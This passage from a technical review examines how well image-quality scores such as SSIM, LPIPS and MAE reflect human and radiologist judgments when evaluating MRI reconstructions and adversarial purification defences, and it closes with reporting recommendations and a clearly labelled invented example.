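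The radiologists reversed SSIM's second and third place in the 4× and 8× tracks, but this is weak evidence against SSIM. The two teams' SSIM scores differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, and the radiologists often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.457 in the 4× track and 0.386 in the 8× track. It was 0.781 in the Transfer track, where the SSIM scores were further apart.

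Radiologists saw only the finalists' reconstructions, so the contest could not show whether SSIM had eliminated one they would have preferred. One team set the air around the head to almost zero, which had no clinical importance but lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, to between 0.4 and 0.5. Leaving the background out of the score would not have put that team in the final, but it would have put ATB in the Transfer final.

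A high score also didn't mean a reconstruction was usable. Several radiologists said they would accept none of the pictures in the 8× and Transfer tracks, although the 8× finalists all averaged above 0.94.

Muckley and colleagues show three pictures in which a network had invented structures:

- Neurospin's 4× reconstruction contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the scan.
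- ATB's 8× reconstruction contained a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edges of a tumour-like mass.
- A reconstruction by ResoNNance contained a false groove in the surface of the brain, or possibly a false vessel.

In other cases, a network turned an abnormality into what looked like normal anatomy. Muckley and colleagues note that the images with invented structures had high SSIM scores, and they knew of no automatic method for detecting such errors. SSIM was therefore a good guide to which team did best overall, but a high score didn't show that a particular scan was correct.

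### More recent expert readings

SSIM fares worse in studies from 2025 and 2026. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues made 1,571 altered versions of 323 chest X-rays by changing display settings such as contrast and sharpness. Radiologists and reporting radiographers rated how usable each picture was for diagnosis on a four-point scale. Fytas and colleagues report that SSIM and PSNR often failed to match these ratings. Changes to display settings resemble the brightness and contrast shifts that viewers can tolerate, so this result is stronger evidence about how SSIM handles harmless changes than about how it handles invented or missing anatomy.

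A super-resolution study reports errors more like the fastMRI failures. In *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026), a network called SegResNet was competitive on several simulated tests, but expert readers rated its images of real patients lower. They found local errors, such as an artery that merged with the structures beside it. The paper attributes part of the discrepancy to the averaging in MAE, PSNR and SSIM, which can hide a local artefact. However, the scores came from simulated scans and the readers' ratings from real ones, so the change in data may also have contributed.

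SSIM can be low because the reference image is flawed. *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) reports that, in a challenge on heart scans, SSIM fell as radiologists rated reconstructions better than the reference scan. A reconstruction that removes noise present in the reference differs from it, so its SSIM drops even though the image is better.

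No one knows how often images with good scores contain clinically important errors. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both a fidelity score and a reader's assessment of the same data. None reported a rank correlation between the two. The count of 18 is a minimum, because it relies mainly on titles and abstracts.

### Whether purification changes the content

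No published study appears to have had people relabel purified images to check whether the content had survived. The nearest evidence is a claim in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) that DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers significantly alter image details. According to the paper, researchers often overlook this because they tune purifiers for accuracy. The paper supports the claim with example pictures, which it also uses to promote a rival purifier. Even if the claim is correct, an altered detail need not change what the picture shows.

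Standard accuracy is a partial check, because a purifier that often turned one kind of object into another would make the classifier mislabel many unattacked pictures. FreqPure's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.0%, so it probably doesn't often change the class of clean images. Standard accuracy doesn't measure changes to details that don't affect the label, such as the number on a house in a picture labelled "house". It also doesn't cover attacked images, where a wrong label could mean either that the perturbation survived or that the purifier changed the object. Asking people to label the purified images, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their digits, would distinguish these cases.

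## Learned perceptual scores as a replacement

Asking people to check every purified image is slow, so several recent papers on purification report LPIPS alongside SSIM. LPIPS was trained on human judgments of image similarity, so it is more likely than a hand-written formula to match what people see. But LPIPS measures distance in the features of a neural network, usually an image classifier, and adversarial perturbations work by disturbing features of that kind.

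### Fitting a score to people's choices

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS (and are not the group behind CMAP), built the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS) to fit it. Each example has an original 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions. Mechanical Turk workers chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. Some distortions were ordinary, such as noise, blur, compression, shifts and warps. Others came from 96 small neural networks trained on tasks such as denoising and colouring. The test data also included the output of published methods that enlarge, deblur or colour pictures or fill in missing video frames.

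A small network took the LPIPS distances from the original patch to each of the two versions and predicted which version people would choose. Training adjusted LPIPS's channel weights to improve these predictions. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS has 1,152 of these weights. None may be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as more alike.

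Five people judged each test example, and a metric's score was the share of them who agreed with its choice. Guessing gives 50%. If p is the share who chose the first version, a person's expected score is p² + (1 − p)². With a four-to-one split, a person would therefore expect to score 68%, while a metric that picks the majority's choice gets 80%. A metric could thus in principle exceed the human reference score in the bottom row of the table.

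| Score | Ordinary distortions | Neural-network distortions | Published methods | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet features before fitting | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| People | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

In predicting human similarity judgments, LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between SSIM and people, and most of that gain comes from the classifier's features before any fitting to those judgments. SSIM does no better than L2 distance overall. It trails LPIPS most on the ordinary distortions, partly because they include shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle and which most purifiers don't cause. On the neural-network distortions, which are closer to a purifier's errors, LPIPS leads SSIM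 by only 4.3 points.

Learned features are likely to help with blur, which purifiers trained on pixel error tend to produce. When Zhang and colleagues compared SSIM with the features of another network, the image pairs that SSIM scored as close but the network placed far apart generally contained some blur.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for classification tended to agree better with people (correlation 0.64). This may not hold in general, since *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which the correlation can be negative. A score's agreement with viewers is therefore a poor predictor of what a classifier will do.

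### Restored and generated images

BAPPS patches are small, and each choice compares only two versions. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings for larger images and more kinds of restoration. It used 250 textured patches of 288 × 288 pixels, with 116 altered versions of each, about 29,000 in all. Many came from denoisers or from super-resolution methods, which enlarge a small picture. Some of the super-resolution methods were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic output by competing with a second network, as MRIC's decoder does.

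Viewers saw an original with two altered versions and picked the one that differed less from it. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020), a longer paper on the same dataset, puts the number of viewers at more than 500. Gu and colleagues turned 1.13 million choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. If two images have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that a viewer picks A is

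$$P_{A>B} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The table gives each score's rank correlation with these ratings. PieAPP and DISTS are other learned scores. VGG is another classifier whose features LPIPS can use.

| Score | Ordinary distortions | Denoisers | Super-resolution aimed at high PSNR | Super-resolution by GANs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
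| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DISTS | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

On denoised images, SSIM and LPIPS with AlexNet perform about equally well, and both do much better than PSNR. IFC, a hand-designed measure from 2005, narrowly has the highest correlation, at 0.744. Replacing SSIM with LPIPS may therefore gain very little for a purifier that works like an ordinary denoiser. The case for learned scores is much stronger on GAN output, where IFC's correlation falls to 0.32, though the best learned score reaches only 0.55.

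The difference matters most when a comparison mixes restoration methods that invent texture with methods that don't. Gu and colleagues list average scores and viewers' ratings for 12 super-resolution methods. The viewers' ranking of the methods has a correlation of −0.58 with the ranking by PSNR, −0.57 with the ranking by SSIM and +0.82 with the ranking by LPIPS. The four methods that viewers rated highest have the four lowest SSIMs. Among the other eight, the correlation for SSIM is positive, at about 0.40.

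ESRGAN, a GAN, had the highest average rating of the 12 methods, while RCAN had the best PSNR and SSIM. ESRGAN's PSNR was 2.7 dB lower than RCAN's, which means about 86% more squared error. But its rating was 79 points higher, enough for viewers to pick its output as the closer one about 61% of the time. Papers that compare diffusion purifiers with conventional denoisers mix similar kinds of methods, so SSIM could rank those methods differently than viewers would. However, the PIPAL ratings date from 2020 and don't include any diffusion purifiers.

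Gu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of scoring GAN output to slight misalignment. Viewers hardly notice when an edge or texture has shifted a little, but most scores penalize it. When Gu and colleagues changed LPIPS's network to tolerate small shifts, its correlation on GAN output rose only from 0.486 to 0.514, so misalignment explains only part of the difficulty.

They also started from an ESRGAN image and searched for the best possible LPIPS at the same PSNR. The resulting image had serious visible artefacts, as did the one from a similar search with DISTS. A learned score is thus less trustworthy for a purifier whose training or search optimized that score, just as SSIM was an unfair basis for comparing CMAP with competing methods.

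### Reversing a score's ranking

Ghildyal and Liu (*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, 2023) tested whether a tiny perturbation could change which of two versions of an image a metric ranks as closer to the original. They used the 12,227 BAPPS test examples on which all five people had chosen the same version. They perturbed the version that the metric ranked as closer until the ranking flipped or the attack reached its limit. PGD could change each pixel value by at most about 3.8 levels out of 255, less than half the common limit for attacks on classifiers.

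The two reversal columns below cover only examples where the metric initially agreed with people. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of all examples where the metric initially agreed with people and PGD failed to reverse its judgment.

| Metric | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel | Still in agreement after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
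| L2 distance | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| WaDIQaM (learned) | 83% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| DISTS (learned) | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

Before the PGD attack, LPIPS with AlexNet matched human judgments more often than SSIM did. Under the attack, it matched them about half as often as SSIM and a third as often as plain L2 distance. DISTS held up best under PGD, so learning from data does not by itself make a score fragile. However, changing one pixel reversed two-thirds of DISTS's correct rankings.

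Simple measures are harder to manipulate than learned scores. A perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε can change an image's MAE or root mean squared error by at most ε, so an attacker can reverse the ranking of two images only if their scores were already close. Learned scores depend on network features, and a small pixel change can affect those much more, as it does inside a classifier.

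The rates also depend on how close the two images were before the attack. On a collection of compressed photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, PGD reversed at least 99% of the correct rankings made by each of L2 distance, SSIM and LPIPS. On another collection at the same size, limited to pairs where more than 85% of people preferred the same image, it reversed 6% for L2 distance, 37% for SSIM and 73% for LPIPS. LPIPS was never more robust than SSIM in these PGD tests.

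Ghildyal and Liu did not ask people to compare the images again after the attack. They relied on their own inspection and on the small size of the perturbation, whose root mean squared error averaged 1.3 levels in the successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet. Sen and colleagues' viewers noticed a PGD pattern on the macaw at about 2 levels, so a careful viewer might spot some of these. That hardly weakens the result, because people had agreed unanimously on which version was closer, and even a visible change of one or two levels is unlikely to alter that choice.

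### Training the score against attack

One possible fix is to train the score on attacked images. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, kept AlexNet fixed and refitted LPIPS's channel weights on BAPPS while an attacker perturbed one of the two distorted versions of each image. They then measured agreement with people again, with and without a PGD attack on one version at ε = 8/255. The averages below are over their six test sets.

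| Score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% |

R-LPIPS recovered about a quarter of the 10 points that LPIPS lost under attack, and scored almost as well as LPIPS on unattacked patches. Agreement on coloured pictures fell slightly in this test, from 58.7% to 58.0%, although Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Under attack, R-LPIPS still scored slightly lower than SSIM does on unattacked BAPPS patches.

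Their other test appears to show a bigger gain. They searched for perturbations of up to 0.05 that moved AlexNet's features as far as possible. Nearly every image then had an LPIPS above 0.5, a distance that, according to earlier work they cite, people can see, while R-LPIPS stayed small. But the small network that turns distances into predicted choices can adapt to distances of any size, so a lower R-LPIPS may partly reflect a different scale. Some of the high LPIPS values may also have correctly reflected visible changes, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255, roughly three times the strength at which Sen and colleagues' viewers noticed FGSM on the panda. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gives no theoretical guarantee.

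### What a learned score measures in a defended image

An attacker who targets a defended classifier is usually not trying to change the LPIPS score, but the perturbation may change it anyway. Ghildyal and Liu computed PGD perturbations for LPIPS with AlexNet and applied them to other metrics. On 2,726 examples where another attack on LPIPS had already succeeded, the perturbations reversed 35% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 21% by SSIM and 8% by L2 distance. On the collection with clearer human preferences, the figures were 11%, 4% and 0.4%. These perturbations targeted a metric, not a classifier, but Liao and colleagues' tests with Inception V3 and V4 showed that attacks on one classifier also carry over to others.

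Any part of an attack that survives purification may therefore raise LPIPS more than its visibility justifies. That makes LPIPS a worse guide to what people see, but possibly a better sign that something harmful to a classifier remains. Results from purifier tests are mixed, with purified images scoring better on LPIPS than attacked ones in MANI-Pure's test but worse in Lei and colleagues' test.

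A low LPIPS is harder to interpret. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse, perturbing the version that LPIPS ranked as further from the original. In 60% of the cases where LPIPS had agreed with people, a small change made the worse version score as closer. Someone who wants a low score can therefore often get one without a matching improvement in the image.

A limit on LPIPS doesn't keep a classifier safe either. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers that earlier researchers had trained to withstand attacks limited by a learned distance. The stronger of two attacks reduced their accuracy to 2.1% and 9.8% while keeping LPIPS to at most 0.5. That limit is loose, since most purified images in the earlier comparisons scored below 0.3, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do at a typical purifier's LPIPS. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser provides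 stronger evidence. Its training target was the protected classifier's own outputs, which are more relevant than AlexNet's features, yet it still failed under adaptive attack.

Content is a separate problem, because LPIPS averages over positions as MAE does. At each position, it compares two lists of activations scaled to unit length. If no activation is negative and every channel weight is 1, the squared difference there cannot exceed 2. A change that reaches a share q of the positions in a layer therefore adds at most

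$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\lVert \hat y_{hw}-\hat y'_{hw}\rVert_2^2 \le 2q$$

where H and W are the layer's height and width, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the scaled activations for the two pictures. Across five layers, a change at 1% of the positions adds no more than 0.1, about the LPIPS of DBLP's purified images. The fitted weights alter the exact figure. Deep layers also respond to wide areas of the picture, so a small patch affects a larger share of their positions than of the pixels. LPIPS should therefore dilute a wrong road sign less than MAE does, but it can still dilute it.

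A score that agrees more closely with viewers may be worse at checking content. Gu and colleagues note that GAN output looks natural but has the wrong details. When they asked viewers to choose quickly which picture was closer to the original, viewers often picked such output over blurrier pictures. A score that predicted those choices perfectly would reward plausible fur or foliage, and nothing in the task would train it to penalize a changed digit on a number plate.

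LPIPS, like SSIM, needs the clean image. No-reference scores don't, but Gushchin and colleagues describe them as more susceptible to attack than scores that use a reference. They also measure something other than closeness to the original. On PIPAL's denoised images, NIQE, a common no-reference score, had a correlation of about zero with viewers' ratings of that closeness.

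## How to report the image quality of a defence

LPIPS, like MAE and SSIM, measures closeness to a clean image. None of the three can support every claim a paper might make about a defended image, so each claim needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement that can support it | Details to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| The defended image is close to its clean image | MAE and SSIM between the two, with LPIPS as an extra | Pixel scale, SSIM settings, the attacked image's own scores |
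| It looks right to a person | Viewers' ratings or choices | Number of viewers, the question, whether they saw the original |
| It shows the same content | Labels from people, or an expert reading | The same people's results on clean images |
| The classifier labels it correctly | Standard accuracy, and robust accuracy under an adaptive attack | Attack, budget, number of steps, method of computing gradients |

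The question viewers answer has to match the author's claim. If the author calls the output indistinguishable from the original, viewers should be able to switch between the two, as they could in Sen and colleagues' test. If the author claims only that the output looks natural, viewers should see it alone.

SSIM can't replace these viewers. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, tested 16 purifiers and asked people about the visual quality of the output. People preferred two restoration networks, MPRNet and Real-ESRGAN, along with DiffPure and its variants. The two networks also had the highest average SSIMs, 0.900 and 0.899, so the score agreed with viewers on those. But Gaussian blur scored 0.887, above DiffPure and both its variants (0.866 to 0.878), so ranking by SSIM would have put blurred images ahead of ones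 from methods that viewers preferred.

People can check whether the content survived by labelling the purified images without seeing the originals. A small sample rules out only frequent failures. If nobody finds a changed label among 100 images, the true rate of changed labels could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Where a detail matters more than the class, as in a medical scan, an expert has to compare the purified image with the original.

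### Baselines

Let x be the clean image, x′ the attacked image, P the purifier and d the MAE between two images. Four distances are worth reporting:

- d(x′, x) is the error of the attacked image with no defence.
- d(P(x), x) is the damage that the purifier does to a clean image.
- d(P(x′), x) is the error of the defended image.
- d(P(x′), P(x)) is the difference that the attack makes to the purifier's output.

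The last three are related by the triangle inequality:

$$d(P(x'),x) \le d(P(x),x) + d(P(x'),P(x))$$

The first distance is the score without any defence, and purified images often score no better. The second and fourth help to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary damage. Ordinary damage made up most of the error of Liao and colleagues' autoencoder. SSIM doesn't obey the inequality, but the same four comparisons are still informative.

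A purifier that adds random noise would give different outputs for x and x′ even if the attack had no effect, because the noise differs between runs. To account for this, the author can use the same noise in both runs or report the distance between two runs on the same clean image.

Blur and JPEG compression belong among the baselines because they are cheap, so a more elaborate purifier should have to beat them. JPEG did surprisingly well, and blur poorly, in the benchmark of defences for image-quality models by Gushchin and colleagues. Preserving the picture is itself a goal for these defences. The right prediction for a grainy photograph is a low score, so a purifier that removes the grain along with the attack may improve the photograph but spoil the prediction. They define the ideal output as

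$$P(x') = \arg\min_{x''} \; |f(x'')-f(x)| + \lambda\,\rho(x'',x)$$

where f is the model's prediction, ρ is a distance between images and λ sets how much that distance counts. For a classifier, the second term would be optional.

In the next table, closeness is SSIM plus PSNR divided by 40. Agreement is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and viewers' ratings. Score error is the average change from the prediction for the clean image, as a percentage of the model's range.

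| Defence | Closeness | Agreement, no attack | Score error, attack ignores defence | Score error, adaptive attack | Agreement, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 0.748 | 60.3% | – | – |
| Gaussian blur | 1.74 | 0.569 | 18.3% | 49.2% | 0.278 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 1.68 | 0.729 | 11.9% | 32.4% | 0.651 |
| DiffPure | 1.52 | 0.566 | 17.5% | 27.6% | 0.466 |
| Flip | 0.55 | 0.768 | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.356 |

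Images are closest to the clean originals when no defence is applied. A version of JPEG that lets an attacker compute gradients beat DiffPure on closeness and on both measures of agreement. DiffPure had a lower score error under adaptive attack (27.6 ± 15.4, compared with 32.4 ± 19.4 for JPEG), but both errors varied so much across attacks and models that the difference is not reliable. A paper that compared DiffPure only with an undefended model would not show how well JPEG did. Blur stayed closer to the clean image than JPEG or DiffPure, but it had larger score errors under both kinds of attack and the lowest agreement under adaptive attack.

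The flipped image scores badly on closeness because the formula compares pixels that no longer correspond. Flipping it back before scoring would give the same score as the attacked image, since flipping removes none of the perturbation and only moves it out of line with the features that the model responds to. An adaptive attacker can design a perturbation for the flipped image, which raises the score error from 9.8% to 88.3%. For a defence that crops, the fair comparison is with the same crop of the clean image.

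### Beyond the average

An average SSIM of 0.90 could mean that every image scored 0.90, or that most scored 0.95 and a few were ruined. Reporting the 5th percentile, the score that 5% of images fall below, distinguishes these cases. Showing the lowest-scoring images lets readers see what went wrong.

Errors can also be concentrated in one part of a picture. In the earlier example, where the picture is perfect except for one 10 × 10 patch, the MAE is 0.001 over the whole picture but 0.195 over a 16 × 16 block that contains the patch. Reporting the MAE of each picture's worst block would therefore reveal an error that the whole-picture average hides, though someone would still have to look at the block to tell whether its content had changed.

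Viewers' ratings give some support to emphasizing the worst areas. Venkataramanan and colleagues raised each local SSIM loss to the fourth power before averaging, so that large losses counted for much more, and the rank correlation with ratings on TID2013 rose from 0.659 to 0.747. On the older collection with five kinds of distortion, their best version, which squared the losses, brought no gain.

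Authors should also compare the quality scores of defended images that the classifier got right with those that it got wrong. One simple measure is how often a random image from the first group has a higher SSIM than a random image from the second. A result near 50% means that SSIM does not indicate which images the classifier gets right. Gushchin and colleagues did something similar in their test of 16 purifiers. They raised the minimum SSIM for including an image and recalculated how far the protected model's predictions were from the correct ones. For most purifiers, this error hardly changed.

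### SSIM settings

The table gives the settings of five of the SSIM implementations that Venkataramanan and colleagues compared, and the rank correlation between each one's scores and viewers' ratings on TID2013.

| Implementation | Window | Shrinks large pictures | Borders | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 8 × 8 square, every 4 pixels | No | Skips incomplete windows | 0.658 |
| libvmaf | 11 × 11 Gaussian | Yes | Skips incomplete windows | 0.755 |
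| scikit-image | 11 × 11 square | No | Reflects the picture | 0.639 |
| scikit-image | Gaussian | No | Reflects the picture | 0.628 |
| TensorFlow | Gaussian | No | Skips incomplete windows | 0.628 |

They credit libvmaf's advantage to shrinking the image, which fits broader patterns inside the window. But libvmaf shrinks only pictures well above 256 pixels on the shorter side, so it leaves the usual 224 × 224 input to an ImageNet classifier at full size. The window's shape mattered much less, though square windows did slightly better than Gaussian ones at small sizes. Widths of 15 to 20 pixels gave a good balance of agreement and speed.

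Colour handling had a larger effect. Ordinary greyscale SSIM had a correlation of 0.634 in this test. A version that treats each pixel's three colour values as one unit reached 0.756 in the YUV colour space but only 0.302 in CIELAB. "Colour SSIM" is therefore too vague a description.

These correlations measure how well SSIM agrees with viewers, not how much the SSIM values differ from one another. Venkataramanan and colleagues say the values usually differ slightly, but noise on smooth areas is an exception. The next table gives the formula's results for a flat mid-grey patch in which each colour value independently moves up or down by 8/255.

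| Setting | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Average of the three colour channels at full size | 0.48 |
| Conversion to grey first | 0.62 |
| Shrinking to half the width and height by averaging | 0.79 |
| Conversion to grey, then shrinking | 0.87 |
| L set to 2 although pixel values run from 0 to 1 | 0.79 |

Converting to grey and shrinking both average out some of the noise, the first across the three colour channels, which vary independently, and the second across neighbouring pixels. The mistake in the last row is easy to make with diffusion models, which often use values from −1 to 1. Replacing an 11 × 11 Gaussian window with a square one changes the result by less than 0.01. A textured patch that already scores 0.96 can gain at most 0.04 from any setting, so the size of the problem depends on how much of a picture is smooth.

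A paper can prevent the confusion with one sentence, such as "We computed SSIM on greyscale images at full size with scikit-image, using an 11 × 11 Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 1.5, pixel values from 0 to 1 and L = 1." The paper should also give the software's version number, since defaults can change.

### Quality scores and the choice of attacks

Image-quality scores can also help predict whether a detector will catch an attack. The detector MagNet passes each image through an autoencoder trained on ordinary images and flags it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes two attacked images with almost the same L2 distance, about 10.7. MagNet and a second detector caught the one from an iterative version of FGSM but missed the one from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest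 point where the label changes.

The paper then tests whether a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, can predict the detector's response from measurements of the perturbation. With L2 distance alone, its predictions for MagNet were right 83.3% of the time. Combining several image-quality metrics raised the accuracy of such predictions above 91%. This is a real and plausible use for the scores, since MagNet itself relies on a distance between two images. The percentages would be easier to judge beside the share of images the detector flags, because always predicting the more common response can also score well.

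Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, found that it is unsafe to use predictions of this kind to test a defence with fewer attacks, choosing one from each group with similar quality scores. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, for each of two classifiers. They trained a predictor on the images from one attack and tested it on the others. Boundary and HopSkipJump use only the classifier's final labels, and a predictor trained on either one predicted detection of the other well. Predictors trained on PGD or on two other attacks were almost useless for the rest. The paper concludes that leaving out attacks can unexpectedly weaken an evaluation.

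The set of attacks must also include adaptive ones, which target the defence itself. Gushchin and colleagues built each differentiable defence in their benchmark into the model under attack. They left the adaptive results for ordinary JPEG blank and tested the differentiable version as a separate defence. Leaving a result blank is better than reporting a figure from an attack that did not target the defence. An author can also attack through an approximation of the defence, as Räber and colleagues did with a compressor.

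HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library, recommends showing performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. For a purifier, this means plotting robust accuracy against both ε and the number of PGD steps. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy rises with ε, as CMAP's did under AutoAttack, the attack is missing perturbations that would work.

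The quality scores should come from the same images as the robust accuracy. Gushchin and colleagues' main results give closeness to the original image only for attacks designed without regard to the defence, so they don't show how well each purifier preserves an image under adaptive attack.

### An example with invented numbers

"Purifier A" is an imaginary defence for an ImageNet classifier, and all the figures in this example are invented. It is tested on 1,000 images with ε at 4/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The adaptive attack runs PGD through the defence and the classifier for 400 steps, by which point accuracy has stopped falling. The quality scores for attacked images come from this attack.

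| Invented measurement | No defence | Blur | JPEG | Purifier A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, clean image through the defence | 0 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| MAE, attacked image through the defence | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| SSIM, attacked image through the defence: mean | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| The same SSIM: 5th percentile | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Mean SSIM when the classifier was right / wrong | none right / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
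| Standard accuracy | 80% | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the attack ignores the defence | 0% | 30% | 42% | 68% |
| Robust accuracy, adaptive attack | 0% | 2% | 6% | 31% |
| Attacked images that people gave the original label, out of 200 | 197 | 195 | 196 | 191 |

These results would support some sentences in a paper's abstract but not others.

| Sentence | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
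| "Under our adaptive attack, Purifier A labels 31% of images correctly, compared with 6% for JPEG." | Yes | The sentence names the kind of attack and gives a simple baseline. |
| "Purified images are further from the originals than the attacked images are." | Yes | MAE doubles, from 0.013 to 0.026, and SSIM falls. |
| "People gave 191 of 200 purified images their original label." | Yes | This covers the class of the object, not smaller details. |
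| "Purifier A restores the clean image." | No | Doing nothing gives better MAE and SSIM. |
| "An SSIM of 0.88 shows that the attack is gone." | No | SSIM is the same whether the classifier is right or wrong. |
| "Purifier A has a robust accuracy of 68%." | No | That figure comes from an attack that ignored the defence. |
| "JPEG preserves content better than Purifier A." | No | A gap of five images out of 200 could be chance. |
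| "Viewers cannot tell purified images from the originals." | No | Viewers only labelled the images; nobody asked them to compare the two. |
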